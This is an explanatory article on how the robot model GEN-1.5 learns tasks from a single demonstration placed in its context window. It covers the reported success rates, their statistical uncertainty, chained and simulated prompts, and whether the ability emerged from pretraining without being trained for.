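# One-shot in-context imitation in the robot model GEN-1.5: how it arose from pretraining and what it implies for scaling

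## What is GEN-1.5, and what is in-context imitation?

GEN-1.5 is a neural network that controls robots. It takes in up to 30 seconds of video, along with other sensor readings, the robot's sense of its own position, and language, and it outputs 100 movement commands per second. Generalist AI's August 2026 post introducing the model, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, reports that GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after someone adds a single 3- to 12-second recording of the task to its input, with no change to the network's weights (the internal numbers set by training). Across ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, these attempts succeeded 59% of the time on average. Adapting earlier robot models to a new task could take tens of thousands of rounds of further training.

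The ability is a case of in-context imitation, in which a robot does a physical task from an example in the model's current input, with the model's weights unchanged. The term combines two older ideas, imitation learning in robotics and in-context learning in language models.

### Policies and imitation learning

A policy is a model that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, write a policy that can use an example as

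π_θ(a | o, d),

which stands for the probability that the policy π, with weights θ, picks the action a when the robot observes o and has the demonstration d to go by. An observation might be a camera image plus the angle of every joint, and an action might be a small shift of the gripper to the left. A demonstration is a recording of the task being done. In its complete form it is a list of observations, each paired with the action taken at that moment: (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), and so on to the end. Some demonstrations lack the actions. An ordinary video of a person opening a jar, for instance, shows what happened but contains no commands that a robot could repeat.

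Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to predict the recorded action from each observation. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives a reward when they succeed. Duan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning tends to need a great many trials, and that specifying the reward can be much harder than demonstrating the task.

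Next-action prediction is behavioural cloning with a memory. The model receives what the robot (or a person) sensed and did up to some moment and predicts the movement that comes next. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post about an earlier model, measures the quality of a prediction by its squared error:

error = ‖a − â‖²

Here a is the recorded action and â (read "a-hat") is the predicted one, both written as lists of numbers. The formula subtracts one list from the other entry by entry, squares each difference and adds up the results. If a person moved a gripper 3 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre down, and the model predicted 1 centimetre forward and 1 centimetre down, the error is 2² + 0² = 4. Where actions were continuous, Duan and colleagues used a squared error of this type as their loss, the quantity that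 training is meant to reduce.

A model with a low prediction error can still fail at a task, because the error compares single predictions with a recording, whereas a robot has to continue from wherever its earlier movements left it. Squared error also favors the average of different actions. If half the people in the data reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, the single prediction with the lowest average error runs straight into the cup. Generalist AI therefore has reason to also report the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which better captures whether a model commits to one of the available options.

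### Weights and context

Training lowers the error by gradient steps. In one gradient step, the training program computes the average error L on a batch of data, works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model takes a very large number of gradient steps on broad data. GEN-1.5 had been in pretraining for more than eight months when Generalist AI described it. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, when the model takes more gradient steps on data from one task.

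A model can also pick up information without any gradient step, through its context window, which is the recent input it can use at once. GEN-1.5's window is 30 seconds long and normally holds what the robot has just sensed and done. For in-context imitation, an operator fills part of the window with a demonstration, which Generalist AI calls a physical prompt, and the rest holds the robot's own most recent observations.

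The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning from in-context learning by where the new information ends up. Fine-tuning turns the weights θ into a new, task-specific set, while in-context learning leaves θ fixed and changes only what the policy receives alongside its observations. A fine-tuned model therefore keeps the task until someone restores the old weights, but a prompted model returns to its original state as soon as the demonstration leaves the context window.

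### In-context learning in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave in-context learning its name. The paper introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, trained to predict the next piece of text. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned such a model for a particular task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the prompt and let the model continue the text.

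Generalist AI illustrates the idea with a prompt that contains the question "Who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*?", the answer "William Shakespeare", and the question "Who wrote *War and Peace*?". The model continues with "Leo Tolstoy". The completed example shows that the reply should be just a name, while the knowledge of who wrote *War and Peace* comes from pretraining.

Brown and colleagues distinguish three settings by the number of examples in the prompt:

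- Zero-shot: the model receives a written instruction and no examples.
- One-shot: it receives one example, usually with an instruction.
- Few-shot: it receives several examples, typically between 10 and 100, as many as fit into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

None of these settings involves a gradient step. How much the examples help depends on the task, and the effect is easiest to see on unusual tasks. In one test, Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation marks and spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these puzzles from the instruction alone, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred. They also trained smaller versions of the model and found that the advantage from examples often grew with model size.

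Brown and colleagues meant the word "learning" to cover both a model that works out a new task on the spot and one that recognises a task from its training.

Generalist AI compares GEN-1.5 with GPT-3, and puts GPT-3's average accuracy across a broad suite of language tasks at about 45% with one example and about 65% with about 100. These figures are best taken as rough. Brown and colleagues present their average over 42 benchmarks as a chart and caution against treating it as a rigorous benchmark, and Generalist AI's figures are close to the scores for the single punctuation puzzle above.

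### Two meanings of "few-shot"

Generalist AI uses "one-shot" as the GPT-3 paper does, to mean that one demonstration goes into the context window and the weights do not change. Its "few-shot" result, an 83% average success rate, comes from 10 gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. By the GPT-3 paper's definitions, this is very light fine-tuning rather than few-shot learning.

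GPT-3's rise from about 45% to about 65% therefore reflects more examples in the prompt, while GEN-1.5's rise from 59% to 83% reflects a small amount of extra training on much more data. Generalist AI has not reported GEN-1.5's success rate with several demonstrations of the same task in its context window, which would be the direct counterpart to few-shot prompting. The window has little room for several demonstrations, since two 12-second ones would leave six seconds for the robot's memory of its own attempt.

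Even "one-shot" can mislead because, as Huang and colleagues note, it refers to how much the robot is taught, not where the robot stores what it learns. The system in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017) could map camera images to actions after a single demonstration, but it was not an in-context learner because it took gradient steps on that demonstration.

### Why show a robot a task instead of describing it

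A language-prompted policy takes its task from a written instruction. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that language usually leaves too much out. An instruction to put away the groceries does not specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face. A demonstration on the same hardware does specify such details, because it records how the robot should move at every instant. Generalist AI similarly argues that showing how to join two Lego bricks is far easier than explaining it.

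Demonstrations also record details that don't matter to the task. A video of someone unzipping a pencil case includes the position of the case on the table, the hand the person used, and perhaps a fumble. The policy has to pick out what belongs to the task and apply it in a scene where the case lies somewhere else, so playing back the recorded movements would fail. Generalist AI's version of in-context imitation is closed-loop, meaning that the robot keeps adjusting to sensor readings while it works.

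### Generalist AI and its data

Generalist AI was founded in 2024. Its chief executive, Pete Florence, is a former senior scientist at DeepMind who helped create RT-2 and PaLM-E (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which brought language and vision models into robot control. His co-founders are Andy Zeng, the chief scientist, and Andrew Barry, the chief technology officer (The Robot Report, 2026). In June 2026 the company raised $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion*, 2026).

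Generalist AI has put much of its effort into collecting data. Text for language models was already on the internet, but there was no comparable store of recorded movements for robots. The common way to collect them is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the commands. Generalist AI considers this expensive and hard to scale, and says operators tend to move slowly because they cannot feel what the robot touches.

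The company instead gives people low-cost devices, such as handheld grippers, to wear or hold while they do physical work in homes, warehouses and factories. Because the person works through a gripper rather than with bare fingers, the gripper's recorded path can replace the commands a robot would have received, so each recording contains both observations and actions. The collection held 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had passed half a million hours. GEN-1.5's two predecessors, GEN-0 and GEN-1, were pretrained without any robot data. People can record physical prompts for GEN-1.5 with the same kind of handheld gripper, and the robot's own past attempts can also serve as prompts.

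### Earlier attempts to teach by showing

The idea of teaching a robot by showing it a task once or a few times is much older than these models. Generalist AI traces it back to the "teach-by-guiding" of the 1954 patent for Unimate, an early industrial robot, and to MIT's Copy Demo of 1970. In 2017 Duan and colleagues used meta-learning, which trains a model on many small learning problems so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Each problem was a layout of two to ten blocks for a robot arm to stack, with 140 layouts for training and 43 others for testing. In each round of training, the network received one full demonstration and a single moment from another demonstration of the same layout, and had to predict the action at that moment. Because both demonstrations showed the same task, the network could predict the action better by looking it up in the full one. On the longer stacking tasks,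 the network also did better with the whole demonstration than with only a view of the finished stack, possibly because the finished stack does not show which block to move first.

Duan and colleagues thus built the use of demonstrations into the training. Generalist AI reports that it did not do this with GEN-1.5 and that the reason the ability appeared "is difficult to pinpoint". This raises the question of where the ability came from, if the training objective did not require it. It also raises the question of whether scaling up pretraining data, model size and computation will make robots better at learning from a single demonstration, and how far that could replace training them task by task.

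## How does one demonstration direct the robot, and how often does it succeed?

To use a physical prompt, an operator loads a recording of the task and starts the robot. Generalist AI tried this on ten tasks, and a little over half of the attempts worked.

### From a recording to a moving robot

Generalist AI starts each trial with a 3- to 12-second recording, either from a person using a pair of handheld grippers or from one of the robot's own runs. Both kinds of recording include movements and sensor data.

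Gripper recordings resemble a robot's own experience more closely than ordinary video does. In August 2026, 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, by journalists at the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, compared the device to a robot hand with a camera that a person holds while working. A recording of the robot should fit its arms even better, but somebody first has to get the robot to do the task. Users would probably start with a human recording and perhaps replace it later with one of a good run by the robot.

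The operator then drags the recording into the context window. Duan and colleagues' block-stacking network received the demonstration as an input of its own. GEN-1.5 has no such separate input, so the demonstration and the robot's recent experience share one window:

π_θ(a | d₁, …, d_k, h₁, …, h_m)

The d's are the moments of the demonstration, the h's are the robot's own most recent moments, and a is the next movement. The input therefore looks roughly like what a robot would receive if it had opened a jar a few seconds ago and now had another closed jar in front of it.

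The demonstration prompt and the robot's current observations must together fit into 30 seconds. A 3-second prompt leaves 27 seconds for observations, and a 12-second prompt leaves 18. Once that space is full, new observations replace the oldest ones, but the prompt remains. With a 12-second prompt, a robot that has been working for 25 seconds no longer has access to the first 7 seconds of its attempt.

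Forgetting earlier steps does little harm in many tasks, because the scene shows how far the robot has got. For example, the robot can see that a zipper is half open without remembering having pulled it. Forgetting matters more when the scene doesn't show what happened earlier. If the robot's grip on a lid slips and it moves on, it might try the same grip again once the first attempt has dropped out of the window.

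A 12-second attempt takes 1,200 movement commands, at 100 per second. If the jar has moved since the recording, the robot cannot copy these commands from the prompt. It has to find the jar in its current camera images, close a gripper around the lid, and then make the twisting movement that the person showed. Generalist AI describes the problem as inferring the goal from the demonstration, drawing on existing knowledge, and improvising from a new starting position.

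The trial doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator who wants the robot to open jars again tomorrow has to load the recording again. For the same reason, the robot wouldn't improve after repeated failures unless someone chose a better prompt.

### The ten tasks

IoT Tech News (2026) lists the tasks in Generalist AI's test:

- twisting the lid off a glass jar
- unzipping a pencil pouch
- retrieving money from a purse
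- folding paper
- stacking two cups
- opening a book cover
- flipping a phone upside down
- removing a vacuum pad
- brushing a cube into a bowl
- sweeping trash with a brush

A person would finish most of these small jobs in a few seconds, but they are fairly varied. Paper and pouches bend, a lid has to be turned, and the robot uses a brush to move an object it never grips. Two of the ten jobs involve sweeping with a brush, so the list covers slightly fewer than ten separate skills.

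Generalist AI reports an average success rate of 59% with one demonstration (standard deviation 10 percentage points) and 83% after fine-tuning for ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task (standard deviation 9 points).

The fine-tuned model's higher score could come from fine-tuning itself, the larger amount of data, or both. The model was fine-tuned on five minutes of recording, which is 25 to 100 times as much as the 3 to 12 seconds in a prompt. Generalist AI reports that prompting sometimes beat one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration data, which suggests that the amount of data explains part of the gap. Comparing the two methods' success rates on all ten tasks, using the same single demonstration for each task, would show how large that part is.

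A 59% success rate is more useful if the robot can try again after a failure. If the second attempt were independent of the first, at least one of the two would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.41² ≈ 0.83), which happens to match the fine-tuned model's rate on a single attempt. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a prompt that causes one failure may well cause another. Someone also has to notice the failure, and the robot can't try again if it has knocked the jar off the table.

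Repetitive work needs a much higher success rate. At 59%, a robot would succeed ten times in a row about once in 200 tries, and at 83%, about once in six. Generalist's *GEN-1: Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery* (April 2026) reports success rates of 99% for the previous model on several tasks, after about an hour of robot data for each. At that rate, a robot would succeed ten times in a row in about nine of ten tries. The tasks were different, such as folding boxes and packing phones, so the models can't be compared directly, but the numbers show how far a first attempt from a prompt is from the reliability that Generalist calls mastery.

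### How much of the spread is chance?

The text of Generalist AI's post does not include the number of trials or the success rate for each task. It also has no results for a robot given no prompt or a prompt for the wrong task. Without these, it is hard to know how much the demonstration contributed, because a robot in front of a closed pouch might try the zipper without being shown.

The number of trials matters because success rates from small tests jump around. Suppose that a robot's true chance of success on a task is p, and that someone runs n independent trials. The binomial formula gives the standard deviation of the success rate they will observe:

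spread = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a robot's true success rate is 59%, its measured rate over ten trials has a standard deviation of √(0.59 × 0.41 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. The robot would often score 4 or 8 out of 10 by chance. The standard deviation falls to 10 points at about 24 trials. Halving it takes four times as many trials, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

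| Trials per task | Spread by chance at 59% success | Spread by chance at 83% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 12 points |
| 24 | 10 points | 8 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 4 points |

Generalist AI gives its ±10 points as a standard deviation without specifying what varied. The most natural reading is that it describes how much the ten tasks differed from one another. The differences between the observed rates then have two sources, and their squares approximately add up:

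observed spread² ≈ true spread² + chance spread²

With ten trials per task, chance alone should have produced a spread of about 16 points, more than the 10 the company reported. Ten equally hard tasks would show a spread that small by luck less than one time in ten. With 24 trials per task, chance would account for the entire spread, so all ten tasks would have to be about equally hard for the robot, which would be surprising for a list that runs from opening a book to unzipping a pouch. With 50 trials per task, the formula gives a spread of about 7 points in the tasks' true success rates, and with 100 trials, about 9. On this reading, the company probably ran at least a few dozen trials per task, unless the tasks were oddly similar in difficulty.

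The average is more certain than the rate on any one task because it pools all the trials. With ten trials on each of the ten tasks, or 100 in total, the formula gives a standard deviation of 5 points. With 24 per task, it would be about 3. So even ten trials per task would be enough to place GEN-1.5's average on these tasks near 59%, but not to rank the tasks reliably. The difference between the scores on two equally hard tasks would have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so scores of 7 out of 10 on cups and 5 out of 10 on paper would be only weak evidence that cups are easier.

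Confidence in the improvement from 59% to 83% also depends on what the ± means. If the 10 and 9 points describe variation between tasks, the uncertainty of each average is smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3 points. The gain of 24 points is then more than five times its own uncertainty, so luck is unlikely to explain it. If the 10 and 9 points are instead the uncertainties of the averages themselves, the gain is less than twice its uncertainty. It would probably still be real, but its size would be unreliable. Success rates for each task under both methods would resolve this, because readers could then check whether every task improved.

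To address this problem, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used experiments designed to give statistically significant conclusions about pretrained robot models. It reports that, across all tasks combined, fine-tuned versions of these models outperformed single-task models given the same task-specific data.

Generalist published more of this detail for GEN-1. It reported that the model serviced robot vacuums more than 200 times in a row and folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without intervention. It also gave a baseline, which is the score of a comparable system without the ingredient under test. On vacuum servicing, for example, a version of the older GEN-0 model without pretraining succeeded 2% of the time, the pretrained GEN-0 50%, and GEN-1 99%. The corresponding baseline for a physical prompt would be GEN-1.5 in the same scene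 with an empty prompt.

The text of the post does not define success for each of the ten tasks, so it is unclear whether a pouch with its zipper three-quarters open counts. It gives no time limit for an attempt and does not state which prompts came from people and which from the robot, or whether the operators tried several recordings and kept the one that worked best. GEN-1.5 can also take language as input, and a written instruction alongside the demonstration would make the test easier.

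### Chained prompts

The operator can put recordings of two different tasks into the context window together. Generalist AI did this with one demonstration of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it. People recorded the two separately, and no recording showed the transition between them. The robot unzipped the pouch and went straight on to take out the money. It repositioned its grippers, took a new grip and recovered from errors using movements that appear in neither recording.

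The company sees this as the beginning of physical prompt engineering, in which people build a long task from a small library of short recordings. For now, the context window tightly limits the length of such tasks. The five minutes of fine-tuning data contained about 50 demonstrations, so an average demonstration lasted about 6 seconds. Four of that length would fill 24 seconds of the 30-second window, leaving 6 seconds for the robot's own experience. A longer sequence would require a larger window or an operator who replaces the prompts during the task. A live recording from Generalist AI shows an operator prompting the same two pouch tasks one after the other.

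The pouch is also an easy case for working out the order, because it must be open before the robot can take money out. The robot could choose its next step from the state of the pouch, without using the order of the recordings. Two tasks that work in either order, such as stacking cups and opening a book, would be a better test. If the robot switched the order of the tasks whenever the operator swapped the prompts, that would show it uses the prompts' order.

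The post's text includes no success rate for chained prompts. As a rough guide, if each half succeeded 59% of the time and the halves were independent, both would succeed about 35% of the time. The true rate could be higher, since the two pouch tasks may be among the easier ones, or lower, since two prompts leave less room for current observations and the second task starts from wherever the first ended.

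### Prompts from a simulator

A prompt can also be a recording of a simulated robot handling simulated objects. A hand-written program, a model trained by reinforcement learning, or a person controls the simulated robot. When Generalist AI placed such a recording in GEN-1.5's context window, a real robot did the task with real objects. The behaviour carried over to different hands and to objects in new positions and sizes.

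Roboticists usually transfer skills from simulators to real robots by training a policy on the task in simulation and then running it on a real robot, where it may fail if, for example, the simulated friction was wrong. GEN-1.5 did not train on the task in simulation or on a real robot. Its pretraining data contained no simulated images or physics, so the simulated prompt was unlike anything in that data. The simulation probably doesn't have to be very accurate, because the recording only needs to show the task. The model has already learned how objects behave from real recordings.

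If simulated prompts work widely, prompts would be easy to produce. A program could vary the simulated scene to generate thousands of recordings, and an operator could pick the most effective one without touching a real object. Generalist AI claims this only for a subset of tasks, and the text of its post doesn't say how many or give a success rate. Testing simulated prompts on all ten tasks, with the same scoring as for recorded ones, would show how much worse the robot performs when its example comes from a simulator.

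### Copying a person's bare hands

In the third variant, a person does the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot tries to do the same. This removes much of what makes a gripper recording helpful. The robot sees the task from across the table rather than from the position of the hands. Fingers can also do things that a gripper can't. And the cameras record no movement commands, so the model has to work out from images alone which of its own movements would have the same effect.

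The recording would presumably enter the context window as ordinary camera input while the robot stays still. A model that only continued the robot's most recent behavior would keep it still. If bare-hand prompting works reliably, it suggests that GEN-1.5 can connect what a person does with what the robot should do, and not only extend a sequence of gripper positions.

This variant has the least evidence. Generalist AI reports that it works "in some cases" but describes it in a single sentence, with no list of tasks and no success rate. It would also be the most convenient of the three for people who work with robots, since they could just do the task themselves, without grippers, a simulator or a recording interface.

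### Limits and access

Generalist AI calls the tasks simple and short, and the success rates modest. It also describes prompted skills as more brittle than fine-tuned ones, although the prompted robot can cope with some disturbances and recover from some of its mistakes. The text of the post does not quantify the brittleness. One could measure it by moving the object progressively further from its position in the recording and noting where the success rate starts to drop for the prompted and fine-tuned models.

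The test also leaves out large areas of manual work. 华尔街见闻 points out that it is unknown whether physical prompts work for complicated soft objects, long tasks or completely unfamiliar surroundings. A fitted sheet, for example, is harder to fold than a sheet of paper. Long tasks are a particular problem for this method because a two-minute demonstration would not fit into a 30-second window.

Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, called the ability to learn a task from one showing a "holy grail" of the field and GEN-1.5 the best result so far in that direction, according to 华尔街见闻. *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026) suggests that the amount of new experience the robot needs may matter more than its 59% success rate. A few seconds is very little, but how much those seconds helped depends on how often the robot would have succeeded without a prompt. If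 it would have managed 50%, the demonstration added 9 percentage points, and if it would have managed 5%, the demonstration added 54.

People outside the company have had limited opportunity to find out. Generalist AI did not announce a public release of the model in its August 2026 post, and as of early November it had published nothing on its blog after that post. By mid-November, it was expanding access to GEN-1.5 and inviting people to join a waitlist.

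## In what sense was the ability not trained for?

Generalist AI came across one-shot prompting while testing how little fine-tuning GEN-1.5 needed to learn a new task. The company says nobody designed the training to produce this ability. Everything it has published is consistent with that, but it is unclear how much ordinary next-action prediction pushes a model towards the same ability anyway.

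### From GEN-0 to GEN-1.5

In November 2025, Generalist AI set out to show with GEN-0 that robot models improve predictably with more data and computation. It trained versions of different sizes and tracked their error in predicting the next action on a task absent from the training data. The version with 1 billion weights stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. The company still relied on fine-tuning to get good results on real robots, and the best success rates came from more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

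GEN-1 followed in April 2026 and needed about an hour of robot data for each task. On the tasks Generalist AI used to compare the two models, average success was 99% for GEN-1, 64% for GEN-0, and 19% for a version without pretraining. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps.

GEN-1.5 was already in pretraining by then. Counting back eight months from August 2026, its run must have started by about December 2025. Generalist AI divides the run into three phases, and throughout them the model's next-action error kept falling on recordings that the company keeps out of training so that a model can't lower its error by memorizing them. The company let the run continue because every metric it tracked was still improving. During the run, it made what it calls "surgical" changes to the architecture and the training algorithm, which it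 credits with step-change gains.

### Down to one gradient step, then none

During the run, the team tried adapting the model to new tasks with fewer and fewer gradient steps. Adaptation took hundreds of steps at first, later tens, and eventually a single step on one minute of recordings. The team then tried using no steps at all. That left the model's input as the only way to give it a demonstration, so the team put one in the context window.

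| Method | Data per task | Gradient steps | Success rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical prompt | 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59% | ten tasks |
| One-step fine-tuning | 1 minute | 1 | 66.5% | one held-out task |
| Ten-step fine-tuning | 5 minutes | 10 | 83% | ten tasks |

The one-step figure comes from a single task, so it can't be placed on a curve between the other two. If the recordings were as short as those in the five-minute sets, one minute contained about ten demonstrations. Larger batches and higher learning rates improved the result, which makes sense because a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move the weights, and a higher learning rate moves them further. The team did not tune the procedure, so one step could probably do better than 66.5%.

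The same point makes the number of steps a loose measure of how fast a model learns, since one large step can do the work of several small ones. The distance that the weights move is more informative. After ten steps, GEN-1.5's weights had changed by less than 0.15%. A natural way to compute such a figure is

relative change = ‖θ₁₀ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, θ₁₀ is the list after ten steps, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list when treated as a vector. Generalist AI takes the small change as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges what the model already knows. Ten steps at settings close to those of pretraining would not have moved the weights far in any case, so the figure is unsurprising by itself. It is more striking that so small a change was enough for an 83% success rate.

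The company also compared the fine-tuned versions with one another and found that each task moved the weights in a different direction. This suggests that the model learned something specific to each task, rather than mostly something all the tests shared, such as how the recordings were made. Noise could also explain the result, because two random shifts of a very large number of weights are almost always close to perpendicular. Fine-tuning the model twice on separate recordings of the same task would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the task determines the direction, both runs should move the weights in similar ways.

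The fewer fine-tuning steps the model took, the more it improvised when something unexpected happened. In one example, the team fine-tuned it for a single step on putting a block into a bowl, then covered the bowl with a sheet of paper. The robot could remove the paper to finish the task, and sometimes it put the paper back afterwards. Generalist AI tentatively suggests that a lightly adapted model stays closer to its pretraining and so has a wider range of behavior to draw on.

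Other pretrained robot models seem to get much less out of so little data. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained policies on a single demonstration in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026). The robots moved roughly in the right direction but rarely finished the task, in some cases less than 5% of the time. To make them reliable, the researchers added reinforcement learning, which took about six hours of practice on a real two-armed robot. They also note that most available policies of this type do not improve consistently from a few demonstrations. Their tasks differ from Generalist AI's, and a single demonstration is less data than a minute of demonstrations, so the size of GEN-1.5's advantage is unclear. Testing GEN-1.5 and these policies on the same tasks with the same demonstrations would measure it.

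Comparing prompting with fine-tuning within GEN-1.5 is cleaner because the model is the same. Prompting sometimes beats one to five gradient steps on the same data, so it can evidently do more than imitate a very small amount of fine-tuning. It may have an advantage because the model can use the demonstration throughout the attempt, whereas a few gradient steps store little of it in the weights.

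### What Generalist AI left out

Researchers who want a robot to learn from demonstrations in its context usually build this into the model or its training. Generalist AI lists several such measures that it did not take:

- It made no architectural changes to promote in-context learning, like the separate demonstration input of the 2017 block-stacking network.
- It used no meta-learning loop.
- It added no auxiliary objectives, which are extra terms in the training error, to encourage improvisation.
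- It built no system for packing examples into the context window during training.

Meta-learning that prepares a model for fast fine-tuning has two levels. The inner level takes one gradient step on a small task. The outer level adjusts the starting weights to minimize the error after this step across many tasks. GEN-1.5 can also adapt in one step, but nothing in its training measured how well it performed after such a step.

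Packing examples has a similar effect on prompting. In the paired training that Huang and colleagues describe, as in the block-stacking experiment, the model receives a demonstration d along with the recent history h from another recording of the same task. The squared error is then

‖a − â(h, d)‖²

and training lowers it directly by improving the model's use of d. For GEN-1.5, the corresponding error is simply ‖a − â(h)‖², with no d. The history h comes from a continuous stretch of a single recording, which the training program picks at random.

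A physical prompt therefore looks unlike anything in training. For example, a prompt that shows a person opening a jar ends with the lid off and held in the gripper. An instant later, the jar is closed again and on another table, and the hands belong to a robot. No continuous recording contains such a jump. GEN-1.5 had to handle the cut and also treat what came before it as relevant to what came after.

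GEN-1.5's training data probably did not teach the prompt format by accident. Text from the internet is full of lists of questions and answers, so GPT-3's training data included documents that looked much like its prompts. GEN-1.5's data showed people doing similar things several times in a row, but never included a splice between two recordings. The company also says it did not engineer the test tasks into the pretraining data, though the data could still contain similar tasks.

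### What next-action prediction already favors

All of this concerns what the company was trying to do. Separately from those aims, training did at least partly push the model towards the ability.

A model predicts movements better if it knows what the person is trying to do. When the history h does not settle this, the best prediction combines the possibilities:

p(a | h) = Σ_k p(a | k, h) · p(k | h)

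Here k is a task, p(k | h) is the probability of that task given the history h, and p(a | k, h) is the probability of the next action a given that task and history. GEN-1.5 need not contain a list of tasks or compute this sum explicitly, but a model whose predictions are closer to the sum will tend to have a lower error.

Suppose a gripper is halfway between a jar and a brush, and will move 2 cm left if the person is opening jars or 2 cm right if they are sweeping. A model that assigns equal probability to both tasks minimizes its expected squared error by predicting no movement, which gives an error of 4. If the previous 20 seconds allow it to identify the task with 90% confidence, its best prediction is 1.6 cm towards the likelier object, and its average squared error falls to 1.44 (0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6²). Gradient steps that reduce the error will therefore tend to strengthen whatever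 in the network uses earlier behavior to infer the current task.

This only works when the history contains something that the current scene lacks. Huang and colleagues point out that if the scene already determines every action, a model can reach the lowest possible error without learning to use earlier evidence. A person with one hand on a half-open zipper will almost certainly pull it, whatever happened 20 seconds ago. Huang and colleagues also warn that a model can lower its error by relying on its previous actions in ways that make a real robot perform worse. GEN-1.5 outputs 100 movement commands per second, and a hand mostly continues its previous motion over a hundredth of a second, so the model can probably remove much of the error by extending the last few movements.

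How much GEN-1.5 gained from inferring the task therefore depends on how often its training data contained moments when a person could have done several things and the earlier seconds helped predict which. One could estimate this by limiting the history to 1, 5, 15 and 30 seconds and measuring the held-out error each time, especially when a person starts something new. If the error at those moments kept falling as the history grew, next-action prediction would have been training the model to use older evidence. Generalist AI has not reported such a measurement.

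Even if the effect were large, training would still differ from physical prompting. In training, the model had to predict what the same person would do next in the same room. With a physical prompt, it has to repeat a finished task in a new scene, often with a different body. The training objective directly favors the first skill, while the second has to come from generalization. GPT-3's in-context learning was also not trained for directly, because its developers trained the model only to continue text.

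There is also some evidence that training a model to predict the next action isn't sufficient. Paxton observes that prompting with demonstrations does not seem to arise naturally in robot models, and that developers often have to train for it specifically. If the objective were enough, the ability should have appeared more often. Those models may have lacked scale, a long enough memory, or both. Memory matters because a policy that receives only the current observation cannot use a demonstration given as a prompt.

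### Choices made for other reasons

GEN-1.5's 30-second window is one of the design decisions that made prompting possible. A 12-second demonstration would not fit into a 5-second window, and in a 15-second window it would leave only three seconds of memory for anything else. Generalist AI presents the window as the model's memory, and remembering the last half-minute is useful to a robot even without prompting. The company can therefore truthfully say that it made no architectural change *to promote* in-context learning, although the architecture was essential to it.

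The "surgical" changes during the run raise the same issue. Generalist AI does not specify what they were or when it made them. One of them could have made the model much better at using distant parts of its context, even if the engineers made it for another reason, such as faster training. For GEN-1, the company had already developed new forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on different parts of its input, so that the model could run in real time. Testing whether a particular change mattered would require the one-shot success rate shortly before and after it, or two training runs that differ only in that change.

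The engineers may also have unintentionally selected for fast adaptation. They say they were encouraged to continue partly because new tasks required less data and computation. If they kept some changes partly because the model then adapted faster, they were doing by hand a little of what the outer level of a meta-learning loop does automatically. The selection would have been weak, since it acted through a limited number of human decisions instead of every gradient step. It would also have favored quick fine-tuning, which doesn't necessarily make a model better at using prompts. This possible selection still makes "not explicitly trained for" a more accurate description than "untrained".

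### Three meanings of "emergent"

Generalist AI calls GEN-1.5's in-context learning emergent. The word can mean that developers did not train for an ability, that they did not expect it, or that it appeared abruptly as models grew. An ability can be emergent in one sense and not in another. For example, a company might be surprised by a skill that had improved steadily for months without anyone checking.

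The evidence for the first meaning is the list of omitted measures, with the qualifications above. The evidence for the second is the company's own statement that the model's breadth came "to our surprise" and that any measurable competence from a prompt was unexpected. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the team had reasons to think the experiment worth trying, even if it did not expect much from it. GPT-3 had provided a famous precedent, the team had worked on in-context learning before, and the shrinking number of gradient steps suggested that none might be needed.

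The third meaning comes from research on language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this definition involves both unpredictability and the size of the improvement. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) would also require evidence from inside the model, such as new internal representations that make it more efficient at solving problems.

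Some of the reaction to GEN-1.5 suggests this third meaning. GeekPark reports that Ted Xiao, the former Gemini Robotics researcher, said the feeling of a sudden leap in ability reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time. Generalist AI writes that adaptation requires negligible resources "past a certain threshold of pretraining".

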